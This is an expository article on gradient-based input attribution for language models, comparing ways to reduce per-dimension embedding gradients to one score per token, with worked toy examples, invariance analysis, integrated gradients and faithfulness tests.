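# Reducing embedding gradients to one score per token

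## From a gradient vector to one score per token

Input attribution methods explain a language model's output by scoring the parts of its input, usually with one score for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes such token scores as the most common form of highlight explanation. Some methods obtain the scores by deleting words and running the model again, others by fitting a simpler model to the original one. Gradient-based methods differentiate the model's output with respect to its input. This gives hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, so these methods need a rule for reducing them to one score. The rule affects which tokens score highest and, in some cases, whether a token appears to count for or against the output.

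### The gradient at the input

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and it splits the review "The acting is superb but the plot drags." into nine tokens, counting the full stop. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector of *d* numbers learned in training. In the base version of BERT, a language model that researchers often use in attribution experiments, *d* is 768.

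The network computes a logit, a raw score for a class, from the nine embeddings. With two classes, a single logit *f* is enough, because the sigmoid function σ(*f*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)) turns it into the probability that the review is positive. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) computes class probabilities with this function. Models with more classes usually have one logit per class and convert the logits to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials.

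Write $e_{ij}$ for component *j* of token *i*'s embedding. The gradient vector of token *i* holds the *d* partial derivatives

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ij}}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, d.$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the logit changes when the corresponding embedding component rises slightly and everything else stays fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all the entries, or 6,912 numbers for nine tokens with 768 dimensions each. Tokens are discrete, so a word like "superb" can't be raised by 0.01. The gradient therefore reaches only the embedding space, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*.

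The logit is one of several outputs a researcher can differentiate. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, treat the logit and the probability as separate cases. In the one-logit sentiment model, both give the same token ranking and signs. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the logit, and this factor is positive and the same for every token. With one logit per class, the gradient of a probability also depends on the gradients of the competing logits, so the ranking can change. A researcher can also differentiate the loss, the error measure that training minimises. The usual loss falls as the probability of the correct class rises, so its gradient has the opposite sign to the gradient of that probability.

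The basic reason to reduce a token's 768 numbers to one is that the single dimensions of an embedding have no meaning a person can interpret, so a separate score for each dimension explains little (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2020, *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*). A person debugging the sentiment model needs a ranking to see whether "superb" mattered more than "drags", an intensity for each word to colour it on a screen, and a sign to see that "superb" pushed towards the positive class while "drags" pushed away from it.

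The choice of rule matters because different rules can rank the same token very differently. Bastings and colleagues give an example in which a BERT sentiment classifier is applied to a sentence containing the token "eastwood". The L2 norm of the gradient gives that token the highest score in the sentence, while the dot product of gradient and embedding gives it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the classifier treats actors' names as evidence of sentiment would not know how to interpret these conflicting scores.

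Whichever reduction is used, a single score per token also cannot show that two tokens mattered together. Sun gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both, but a separate score for each occurrence does not record the match.

### The reductions

The table lists the common formulas. All sums run over the *d* dimensions of one token, and "same ranking" means the same order of tokens within one text.

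| Reduction | Score of token *i* | Can it be negative? | Same ranking as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product score | $\sum_j g_{ij}\,e_{ij}$ | yes | mean over dimensions of gradient times embedding |
| Absolute dot product | $\lvert \sum_j g_{ij}\,e_{ij} \rvert$ | no | none of the others |
| L1 norm | $\sum_j \lvert g_{ij} \rvert$ | no | mean of absolute values |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_j g_{ij}^2}$ | no | squared L2 norm |
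| Squared L2 norm | $\sum_j g_{ij}^2$ | no | L2 norm |
| Signed mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j g_{ij}$ | yes | signed sum |
| Mean of absolute values | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \lvert g_{ij} \rvert$ | no | L1 norm |
| Norm of the product | $\sqrt{\sum_j (g_{ij}\,e_{ij})^2}$ | no | none of the others |

The dot-product score, also called gradient times input, goes back in text models to Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. To get a derivative with respect to the word itself, they wrote each word as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the word's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the embedding table by this vector gives the word's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the entry that holds the 1 is the dot product of the gradient vector and the embedding. Denil and colleagues used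 the absolute value of this derivative, reasoning that when it is large, a small change to the word changes the output a lot.

The norms leave out the embedding's values and measure only how steeply the output responds to small changes around the embedding. Zhang and colleagues use the squared L2 norm, as do Sushil and colleagues, who call it "L2 norm". The signed mean averages the gradient entries without weighting them by the embedding, so its sign shows whether the output would rise or fall if every component of the embedding increased by the same small amount.

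The norm of the product and the dot-product score combine the same *d* products in different ways. The dot product adds them directly, so positive and negative products cancel, while the norm squares them first, which removes their signs and prevents cancellation.

Dividing by *d* doesn't change the ranking within a text, because *d* is the same for every token. The mean of gradient times embedding therefore ranks tokens as the dot product does, and the mean of absolute gradients ranks them as the L1 norm does. Taking a square root also preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so the two L2 rows give the same ranking. The eight formulas produce at most six different rankings.

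The two L2 rows rank individual tokens the same way, but they can rank longer units differently when token scores are combined, as Sushil and colleagues do by averaging over short word sequences. Suppose one two-word phrase has L2 norms of 3 and 1, and another has 2.1 and 2.1. The average norms are 2 and 2.1, so the second phrase ranks higher. The average squared norms are 5 and 4.41, so the first phrase ranks higher.

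Papers also use "mean" for different scores. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, define mean and L2 aggregation for whatever per-dimension scores a method produces. Their mean is the dot product divided by *d* for gradient times embedding, and the L1 norm divided by *d* for their plain-gradient method, which returns absolute values. Bastings and colleagues use the signed mean of the raw gradient in their experiments. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, describe averaging and the L2 norm as the two most common choices in the work they follow, and apply both to the gradient and to gradient times embedding.

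Recent papers reduce the gradient in different ways. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a defence against hidden triggers in language models, takes the L2 norm of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. *GBC* (2026), on optimising systems of cooperating models, offers both the L1 norm and the product with the input. It then takes the average or maximum over all tokens in a text, so its "mean of L1 norm" is an average across tokens.

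Signed scores can be sorted from highest to lowest, which puts the strongest support for the class first and the strongest opposition last, or by absolute value, which puts both near the top. The sign also depends on the class being explained. A token can have one score per class, and Atanasova and colleagues expect a strong clue to score high for the predicted class and well below zero for the others. Bastings and colleagues reverse some of their rankings so that a positive score always means support for the prediction.

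### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the output only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and the output may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the trouble with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At *x* = 2 its gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit for an output that it plainly caused. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $e'$ that stands for missing information, for text usually embeddings made entirely of zeros. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input in *m* small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

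$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = (e_{ij} - e'_{ij}) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{ij}}.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, apart from the error of using finitely many steps. This property is called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are enough to bring the sum within 5% of this difference, and advise checking it. The zero baseline is a convention. The course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* also list padding tokens, mask tokens and the average embedding, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

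Integrated gradients also give one number per embedding dimension, so they need a reduction just as the plain gradient does. Summing over the *d* dimensions gives token scores that keep their signs and still add up to the change in the model's output. Taking a norm loses both properties. The description "integrated gradients with the L2 norm" is also ambiguous, because Poerner and colleagues take the norm of the averaged gradient before any multiplication by the embedding, while Zhang and colleagues multiply first, then square and add.

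### Faithfulness, plausibility and the tests for them

Which reduction is better depends on what the scores are for. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two. For example, they warn that a judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend alongside an explanation that looks sensible but has little to do with how the model reached its prediction. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs.

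Every test of faithfulness is indirect because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare the scores with it. The most common kind of test deletes or masks the highest-scoring tokens and measures how far the model's confidence or accuracy falls. A steep fall counts in favour of the scores. Atanasova and colleagues mask 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens in order of score and summarise the resulting curve in one number. Two related measures are also common. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the top tokens, where a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, where a small drop is good.

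The main objection to removal tests is that a review with its most important words cut out is unlike the model's training data. Zaman and Belinkov note that the probability may fall because the input has become unusual, even if the missing words did not matter. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same problem with images. They could not tell whether an effect came from the damaged input, a misbehaving model or a bad attribution method, so they turned to formal requirements such as completeness instead. Sun treats removal tests as specific diagnostics to read alongside others.

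A second kind of test uses data for which the right answer is known in advance. Poerner and colleagues join fragments of different documents and check whether the top-scoring word for the predicted class lies in a fragment of that class. Bastings and colleagues insert artificial tokens that determine the label, train a model on the altered data, and check whether those tokens rank highest. These tests don't require people to judge the explanations or tokens to be removed from the input. However, they assume that the model relies on the clue the tester has in mind. Bastings and colleagues check this by requiring near-perfect accuracy on texts where only the inserted tokens predict the label, and chance accuracy from a model that never saw those tokens in training.

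A less common approach compares explanations with one another. If two inputs are similar and the model treats them similarly, faithful scores for them should also be similar. Zaman and Belinkov apply this to translations of the same sentence, which are natural text, unlike sentences with missing tokens.

The remaining kind of test compares scores with human highlights. Annotators mark the words that justify a label, and the tester measures how well the ranking puts those words first. Sun describes this agreement as a common proxy for plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it should not count as evidence of faithfulness, because annotators mark what ought to matter. Poerner and colleagues give an example from a collection of newsgroup posts. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier has probably learned to use the name as a clue. One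 of their explanation methods marks the name as relevant, but the human annotator does not. The method therefore scores worse against the human highlights, even though it is probably right about the model.

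## What the dot product and the norms each measure: a worked example

Denil and colleagues wanted to cut film reviews down to the sentences that carry the reviewer's opinion. They trained a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the text, to label IMDB reviews as positive or negative. The network built a vector for each sentence from its word embeddings, then a vector for the whole review from the sentence vectors. Each sentence therefore had its own vector and gradient, which the researchers had to turn into a single score.

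Their dot-product score starts from a word's one-hot vector. With *W* for the embedding table, which has one column per word in the vocabulary, and $x_i$ for the one-hot vector of token *i*, the token's embedding is

$$e_{ij} = \sum_k W_{jk}\,x_{ik}.$$

If entry *k* of the one-hot vector rises by a small amount, each component $e_{ij}$ rises by $W_{jk}$ times that amount. The chain rule adds up the effects of these *d* changes on the output:

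$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ik}} = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ij}}\,W_{jk} = \sum_j g_{ij}\,W_{jk}.$$

When *k* is the token's own index in the vocabulary, this is the dot-product score. For any other *k*, it is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding of a word that is not at that position in the text. Denil and colleagues scored sentences the same way, by imagining a table with a column for every possible sentence.

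The method differentiates a loss that compares the network's output with the opposite of its own prediction. A sentence that supports the prediction raises this loss and one that contradicts it lowers the loss, so the sign of the derivative distinguishes the two. The method then takes the absolute value, so a sentence that contradicts the prediction can rank as high as one that supports it.

To test the extracts, Denil and colleagues trained a Naïve Bayes classifier on full reviews. It labelled 83.04% of the full test reviews correctly, and 82.84% when given only the extracted sentences, which made up at most 20% of each review. Randomly chosen sentences gave 73.20%, the same scoring method on a shallower network gave 79.70%, and the first and last sentences of each review gave 68.62%. So the scores did find sentences that carry sentiment. The experiment does not show how much of this was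 due to the dot product, because they tried no norm on the same network. It also measures what the Naïve Bayes classifier could recover, which may differ from what the convolutional network relied on.

Their reason for using the absolute value is that a small change to a high-scoring word moves the output a lot. This holds only for a small change in the word's one-hot entry, which stretches or shrinks the word's own embedding. Swapping the word for another one moves the embedding in a different direction, and the dot-product score doesn't measure how the output changes in that direction.

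### Four tokens scored by hand

Take a toy review of four tokens, "the superb dull film", with two-dimensional embeddings and a score that is linear in them:

$$f = \sum_i \sum_j g_{ij}\,e_{ij}.$$

The weights $g_{ij}$ are fixed for each position, so the gradient at a position is the same whatever word is there. A positive score means a positive review.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Products by dimension | Dot-product score |
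|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| dull | (1, 1.5) | (0.5, −1) | 0.5, −1.5 | −1.0 |
| the | (1, 1) | (2, −2) | 2, −2 | 0 |
| film | (0.5, 2) | (1.2, 0) | 0.6, 0 | 0.6 |

The dot products sum to 1.1, which is the model's score. The sigmoid function turns this into a probability of 0.75 that the review is positive. The eight reductions give the following scores:

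| Reduction | superb | dull | the | film | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product score | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | superb, film, the, dull |
| Absolute dot product | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | superb, dull, film, the |
| L1 norm | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 | the, dull, film, superb |
| L2 norm | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.83 | 1.20 | the, film, dull, superb |
| Squared L2 norm | 0.50 | 1.25 | 8.00 | 1.44 | the, film, dull, superb |
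| Signed mean | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | film, superb, the, dull |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.60 | the, dull, film, superb |
| Norm of the product | 1.12 | 1.58 | 2.83 | 0.60 | the, dull, superb, film |

All six rankings are different. The token "the" ranks first by L1, L2 and the norm of the product, but last by the absolute dot product. The token "superb" ranks first by both the signed and the absolute dot product, and last by both gradient norms. The order of "dull" and "film" is reversed between L1 and L2.

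### Removing a token and changing it

Setting the embedding of "the" to (0, 0) leaves the score at 1.1, because the two products in its dot product cancel. Zeroing "superb" lowers the score by 1.5 to −0.4 and the probability from 0.75 to 0.40, so the predicted label flips. Zeroing "dull" raises the score to 2.1, and zeroing "film" lowers it to 0.5. In each case the score changes by exactly the token's dot product.

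The same relation holds approximately for other differentiable models. A small change $\delta$ in a token's embedding changes the output by about $\sum_j g_{ij}\delta_j$. Zeroing the embedding means $\delta = -e_i$, so the output should fall by about $\sum_j g_{ij}e_{ij}$. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as this first-order estimate. The estimate is exact in a linear model but may be poor in a neural network, because zeroing the embedding is not a small change.

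Replacing "the" with a word whose embedding is (1, 0.5) lowers the second component by 0.5. That component's weight is −2, so the score rises by 1.0. Deleting "dull" would have raised it by the same amount. The dot-product score of 0 for "the" does not show this effect, but the one-hot derivatives do. The entry for the new word is 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, the entry for "the" is 0, and their difference is the effect of the swap.

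A gradient norm measures how large the effect of a small change could be. Suppose the embedding may move a distance ε in any direction. The largest first-order change in the output is then

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \sum_j g_{ij}\delta_j = \varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j g_{ij}^2},$$

which is ε times the L2 norm, and the best move is straight along the gradient. If instead each component may move by up to ε on its own, the best move shifts every component by the full ε in the direction that raises the output:

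$$\max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} \sum_j g_{ij}\delta_j = \varepsilon \sum_j |g_{ij}|.$$

If each component of the embedding can move by up to ε, the score can rise by up to ε times the L1 norm. The L2 norm instead limits the length of the whole step, which is why the two norms disagree about "dull" and "film". With ε = 0.5, a step of length ε can raise the score by up to 0.60 at "film" and 0.56 at "dull". When each component can move by 0.5, the maximum rise at "film" is still 0.60, because its second component has no effect on the score, but at "dull" it is 0.75, because both components matter.

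For any vector, the L1 norm is at least as large as the L2 norm and at most $\sqrt{d}$ times as large. The two are equal when a single dimension holds the whole gradient, as with "film", and the ratio reaches $\sqrt{d}$ when all entries have the same magnitude, as with "superb" and "the". For *d* = 768 the maximum ratio is about 27.7, so the two norms could in principle rank tokens very differently. But if the entries of every token's gradient were independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, the ratio would be close to 22 for every token and the two rankings would nearly coincide. Disagreement between the rankings therefore suggests that some tokens have their gradient concentrated in far fewer dimensions than others.

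*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the L2 norm to bound how much the log-probability of a model's next token can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. To first order, the difference is at most the L2 norm of the gradient times the distance between the two prompts' embeddings, so a small norm means that rewording the prompt barely changes the log-probability. The bound can be loose for a single word, because a word can only be replaced by another word, and there may be no word in the direction of steepest change.

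*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with an investment example. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the money in one investment plus 10 times the money in a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and only $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000. Both rankings are correct, although the derivatives and the contributions put the investments in opposite order.

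In this example, gradient norms correspond to the derivatives and the dot product to the contributions. Ancona and colleagues argue that contributions are usually what people want from an explanation, while sensitivities are useful for finding small changes that make a model fail. In the toy review, "superb" explains why the model predicted "positive", while "the" is the place to look for a one-word swap that could change the prediction. Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, also dispute that sensitivity and importance are the same, and report experiments in which gradients did not necessarily find the important features.

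Norms also don't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction, as both *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) and *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) point out. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) explains that a low score more likely marks a word that doesn't matter to the classifier than one that opposes the prediction. In the toy review, "superb" has the lowest gradient norm, although it supports the prediction most strongly.

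### Angles and cancellation

The dot product also has a geometric form:

$$\sum_j g_{ij}e_{ij} = \lVert g_i\rVert_2 \,\lVert e_i\rVert_2 \,\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the gradient and the embedding. "Superb" has the shortest gradient, 0.71, but the longest embedding, 2.24, and the two point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95. "The" has by far the longest gradient, 2.83, but it stands at a right angle to the embedding, so the cosine and the dot product are both zero. A large norm next to a dot product near zero therefore indicates that the output is sensitive at that position, but in directions other than the one the word's own embedding points in. In BERT, layer normalisation can contribute to such near-zero products.

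The toy model itself adds 2 and −2 for "the", so the word contributes nothing to the score. Cancellation between dimensions therefore reflects what the model computes, though people sometimes treat it as a loss of information that a better reduction would avoid. The norm of the product for "the" is 2.83, the highest in the text, even though removing the word changes nothing. Each product on its own is the effect of zeroing one dimension of the embedding. But removing a word zeroes all its dimensions at once, and the norm of the product doesn't correspond to that or to any other single change to the token.

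### Scores that add up to the output

In the toy model, integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same four scores as the dot product, because the gradient being averaged is constant along the whole path. Ancona and colleagues prove a more general result. They consider the requirement that the scores of every subset of features add up to the change in the output when that subset is set to zero. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, two related backpropagation methods and zeroing one feature at a time all meet this requirement only if the model behaves linearly, and then they all give the same scores. One number per feature cannot represent the interactions in a non-linear model. Ancona and colleagues saw the linear case in practice with a very shallow network for IMDB reviews, on which all the methods agreed.

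For non-linear models, integrated gradients keep only completeness, which concerns the total over all features. Reducing each token's attributions to one score preserves completeness only if that score is their signed sum over dimensions. In the toy example, the L2 norms add up to 5.85 and the norms of the product to 6.13, and neither total is related to the model's score of 1.1. The sum of plain dot products also need not match the output once the model is non-linear.

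Some researchers use two reductions side by side. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) explain a medical question-answering model's uncertainty about its chosen answer, measured as the gap between an upper and a lower probability. They use a form of integrated gradients that averages over many other prompts as baselines, and rank tokens by the L2 norm of the resulting contributions. To check the calculation, they add up the signed contributions and compare the total with the actual change in uncertainty.

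This check found errors that the ranking did not reveal. When Achara and colleagues repeated the calculation with more samples on four artificial test cases, the order of the tokens hardly changed (median rank correlation 0.995). But the signed contributions missed the true change by a median of 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the tolerance of 0.01. With a baseline of zero embeddings, the rank correlation was still 0.984, but the median error was 0.64. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the underlying values are accurate. The norm ranking did pass a different test. On 100 medical exam questions per model, zeroing the top token changed the uncertainty more than zeroing random tokens did, by 0.038 for SmolLM3-3B and 0.045 for Llama-2-7B.

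A correct total doesn't guarantee correct scores either. In the toy review, giving 1.1 to "film" and zero to the other tokens would produce the same total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists further axioms that single out integrated gradients, such as that a feature that doesn't affect the model's output must score zero. It cautions that every such uniqueness proof starts by assuming a class of methods and a path.

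Arras and colleagues tested individual scores on tasks where they knew what the scores should be. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to add or subtract two numbers hidden among irrelevant ones. Good scores should correlate with the two numbers, negatively for the one that the network subtracts, and should be close to zero elsewhere. Across 50 networks per task, the dot product correlated with the two numbers at above 99.9% for addition, and at 97.9% and −98.8% for subtraction. Arras and colleagues left the squared L2 norm out of the results because it did poorly. It also could not have produced the minus sign, because it is never negative.

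On subtraction, zeroing the inputs one at a time gave the two relevant numbers only 25.4% of the total score, against 98.3% for the dot product. Arras and colleagues think this is because the networks never saw sequences with a missing number during training. However, the task's output is a linear function of the inputs, which favours the dot product.

### Where zero lies

The dot product measures a token's effect relative to the zero vector, and the position of zero in embedding space is partly a convention. Subtracting 1 from the second component of every embedding in the toy model, and adding a constant to the score to compensate, leaves the output and gradients unchanged for every possible text. The embeddings become (2, 0) for "superb", (1, 0.5) for "dull", (1, 0) for "the" and (0.5, 1) for "film", with dot products of 1.0, 0, 2.0 and 0.6. "The" has moved from no contribution to the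 largest one, and "dull" no longer counts against the prediction. The dot products add up to 3.6, and the constant of −2.5 brings the total back to 1.1.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks on images of handwritten digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received the same images with values from −1 to 0. The networks had the same weights, and a constant in the first layer cancelled the shift, so they made the same predictions. The plain gradient gave the same heatmap for both networks, while gradient times input gave different ones. The researchers could also choose a shift that made a checkerboard pattern appear in the explanation of a digit.

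Such a shift doesn't change gradient norms, but they depend on another convention, the scale of each embedding component. Doubling the first component of every embedding and halving the weights that multiply it leaves every output unchanged but halves the first component of every gradient. The L2 norm falls to 1.03 for "dull" and 0.60 for "film", so L2 now ranks "dull" above "film". The dot products stay the same, because the doubling and the halving cancel.

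We can also rotate the embedding space and undo the rotation inside the model. After a rotation of 45 degrees, "the" has the embedding (1.41, 0) and the gradient (0, −2.83). Both of its elementwise products are now zero, so the norm of the product drops from 2.83, the highest in the text, to 0, the lowest. Single embedding dimensions have no meaning of their own, so a score that depends this strongly on the choice of axes is hard to defend.

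| Rewriting that leaves every output the same | Reductions that keep their values | Reductions that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Add one vector to all embeddings | L1, L2, signed mean | dot product, absolute dot product, norm of the product |
| Rescale each dimension separately | dot product, absolute dot product, norm of the product | L1, L2, signed mean |
| Rotate the embedding space | dot product, absolute dot product, L2 | L1, signed mean, norm of the product |

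No reduction keeps the same score under all three changes. A small variation on the dot product does, if the score measures the difference from a reference token with embedding *r*, as $\sum_j g_{ij}(e_{ij} - r_j)$. The reference moves with all the other embeddings, so the score stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues found something similar for integrated gradients. A baseline of zeros gave different heatmaps for the two digit networks, while a baseline made from the darkest pixel value in the data gave identical ones. The darkest-pixel baseline didn't work for the checkerboard shift, because that shift differed from pixel to pixel.

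For text, it is hard to find a reference that represents the absence of a word. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, although they concede that it is not a valid input to a text model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a stronger candidate for models that fill in masked tokens, which is the embedding of the mask token. Its model learns to fill in these tokens at every position, so the embedding comes to represent missing information. Models that generate text from left to right have no mask token and were never trained on zero embeddings.

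A reference made from real text can also fail. Achara and colleagues compared a prompt that included a medical test result with the same prompt without it. Adding the result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To align the two prompts token by token, they had to pad the shorter one and could not keep all of it unchanged. Relative to this altered reference, the uncertainty rose by 0.003. The integrated gradients summed to almost exactly 0.003, so the completeness check passed even though they no longer explained the original drop of 0.479.

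### When the output has gone flat

The dot product and the gradient norms both start from the gradient at the input, so they fail when that gradient is zero. Suppose the toy model caps the contribution of "superb" at 1. Its weighted sum is 1.5, well above the cap, so the model's score is now 1 − 1 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.6. A small change in the embedding of "superb" no longer affects the model's score, so its gradient is (0, 0) and every reduction gives it a score of zero. Yet removing "superb" lowers the model's score from 0.6 to −0.4, and it is the only token whose removal makes the prediction negative.

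Integrated gradients recover the contribution of "superb" to the score. Along the path from zero to the real embedding, this contribution rises for the first two thirds and then stays flat. The average gradient is therefore two thirds of (0.5, 0.5), and its dot product with the embedding (2, 1) is 1.0, which is what the token adds to the score.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a harder case, in which the output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for both, and setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1. Similarly, in a review with two glowing adjectives, the norm, the dot product and the deletion of single words could all suggest that neither adjective matters. For the capped sum, integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each input a score of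 0.5.

The 2016 version of Shrikumar and colleagues' work shows a similar failure in a network trained to recognise DNA sequences that contain the patterns GATA and CAGATG. Each position in the input is a one-hot vector with one entry per possible letter, so gradient times input is just the derivative for the letter that is present. In the sequence they display, gradient times input missed GATA entirely, although the network needs both patterns for a positive answer. Their method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, found both.

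It is less clear how often this happens in large language models. The best measurements concern vectors inside the network rather than input embeddings, but the arithmetic is the same. In activation patching, researchers replace an internal vector with the corresponding one from another input, run the model again and record the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change as the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two vectors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the error as the true change minus this estimate, so the error consists of all the higher-order terms that a single gradient leaves out.

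The error can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for connections between parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large on average. *AtP* (2024) traces many of the missed effects to the attention mechanism, which decides how much each token draws on the others. The attention weights come from a softmax, a function whose gradient is close to zero when one token already receives nearly all the attention.

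*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still treats the adequacy of the first-order estimate as an open problem. In its partial test on matched sets of inputs, taking the gradient halfway between the two vectors roughly halved the error. This works for the same reason integrated gradients do.

Denil and colleagues' one-hot entry also has a present-day counterpart. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give each piece of a prompt a weight from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully removed) and differentiate the log-probability of the model's answer with respect to that weight. The weight acts inside every attention head and does not scale the embedding, and they note that researchers have not agreed on how to implement such partial removal. Because linear estimates can understate the effect of a deletion, they also estimate the higher-order terms. In a test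 on Llama-3.2-1B with twelve short passages, one of which answered a question, the first derivative was already largest for that passage, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the answer the most.

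## Deleting words in order of score: convolutional and recurrent classifiers, 2016 to 2019

The toy review used a linear model with two numbers per word. Trained classifiers are non-linear and use hundreds of numbers per word, so it takes an experiment to show which reduction finds the words they rely on. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) ran such an experiment in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, using a convolutional network that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics, such as space, medicine and motorcycles. Each token is a whole word, represented by a fixed vector of 300 numbers. The network has 800 filters, each covering two neighbouring words. It keeps only each filter's highest value in the post, and a linear layer turns these 800 values into one logit per topic. The network labelled 80.19% of the test posts correctly.

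The researchers scored words in two ways. The first, which they call sensitivity analysis, is the squared L2 norm of the gradient. The second, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the logit and passes it back layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution to the units above. They sum these shares over the dimensions of a word's embedding, so a word's LRP score can be positive or negative, and the scores of all the words add up to roughly the logit.

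### Both ends of the ranking

For each of the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, Arras and colleagues scored every word once, on the intact post, for the logit of the true topic. They then set word vectors to zero one at a time and tracked the classifier's accuracy. They deleted the highest-scoring words first in posts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the lowest-scoring words first in posts that it had labelled wrongly.

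On the correctly labelled posts, accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. A steep fall means that the highest-ranked words include ones the network needs for the right answer. It is little evidence about the sign of the score, because a score that is never negative can also rank supporting words highly. The bottom of the ranking also goes untested, since deleting a word that counts against the true topic cannot improve a label that is already right.

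On the posts that the network misclassified, accuracy starts at zero and can only rise as words are deleted. Some words in these posts pulled the network away from the true class, and a score that separates evidence against a class from evidence for it should rank those words lowest. In a later experiment by the same group, a sentiment classifier labelled "it never fails to engage us" as very negative, although the true label is very positive. The word "fails" should therefore have a strongly negative score for the class "very positive", and deleting it should move the prediction towards the right label.

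Deleting words by LRP score changed accuracy the most, whether deletion started from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Deleting the words with the highest squared norms lowered accuracy faster than deleting random words, but more slowly than deleting by LRP score. Deleting the words with the lowest squared norms did worse than random deletion, changing accuracy less.

Arras and colleagues attribute this partly to the norm having no sign. Words with low norms tend not to matter, whereas words with the lowest LRP scores count against the class. Random deletion sometimes removes such a word and corrects the label by luck. In this network, small norms are often exactly zero, because only each filter's highest value reaches the next layer. A word outside every pair that produced one of those values has zero gradient, and removing it usually changes nothing.

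The same problem appeared in individual posts. In a post about space, LRP gave the word "ride" a strongly negative score for topics other than motorcycles, but the squared norm faintly highlighted it as if it were evidence for those topics.

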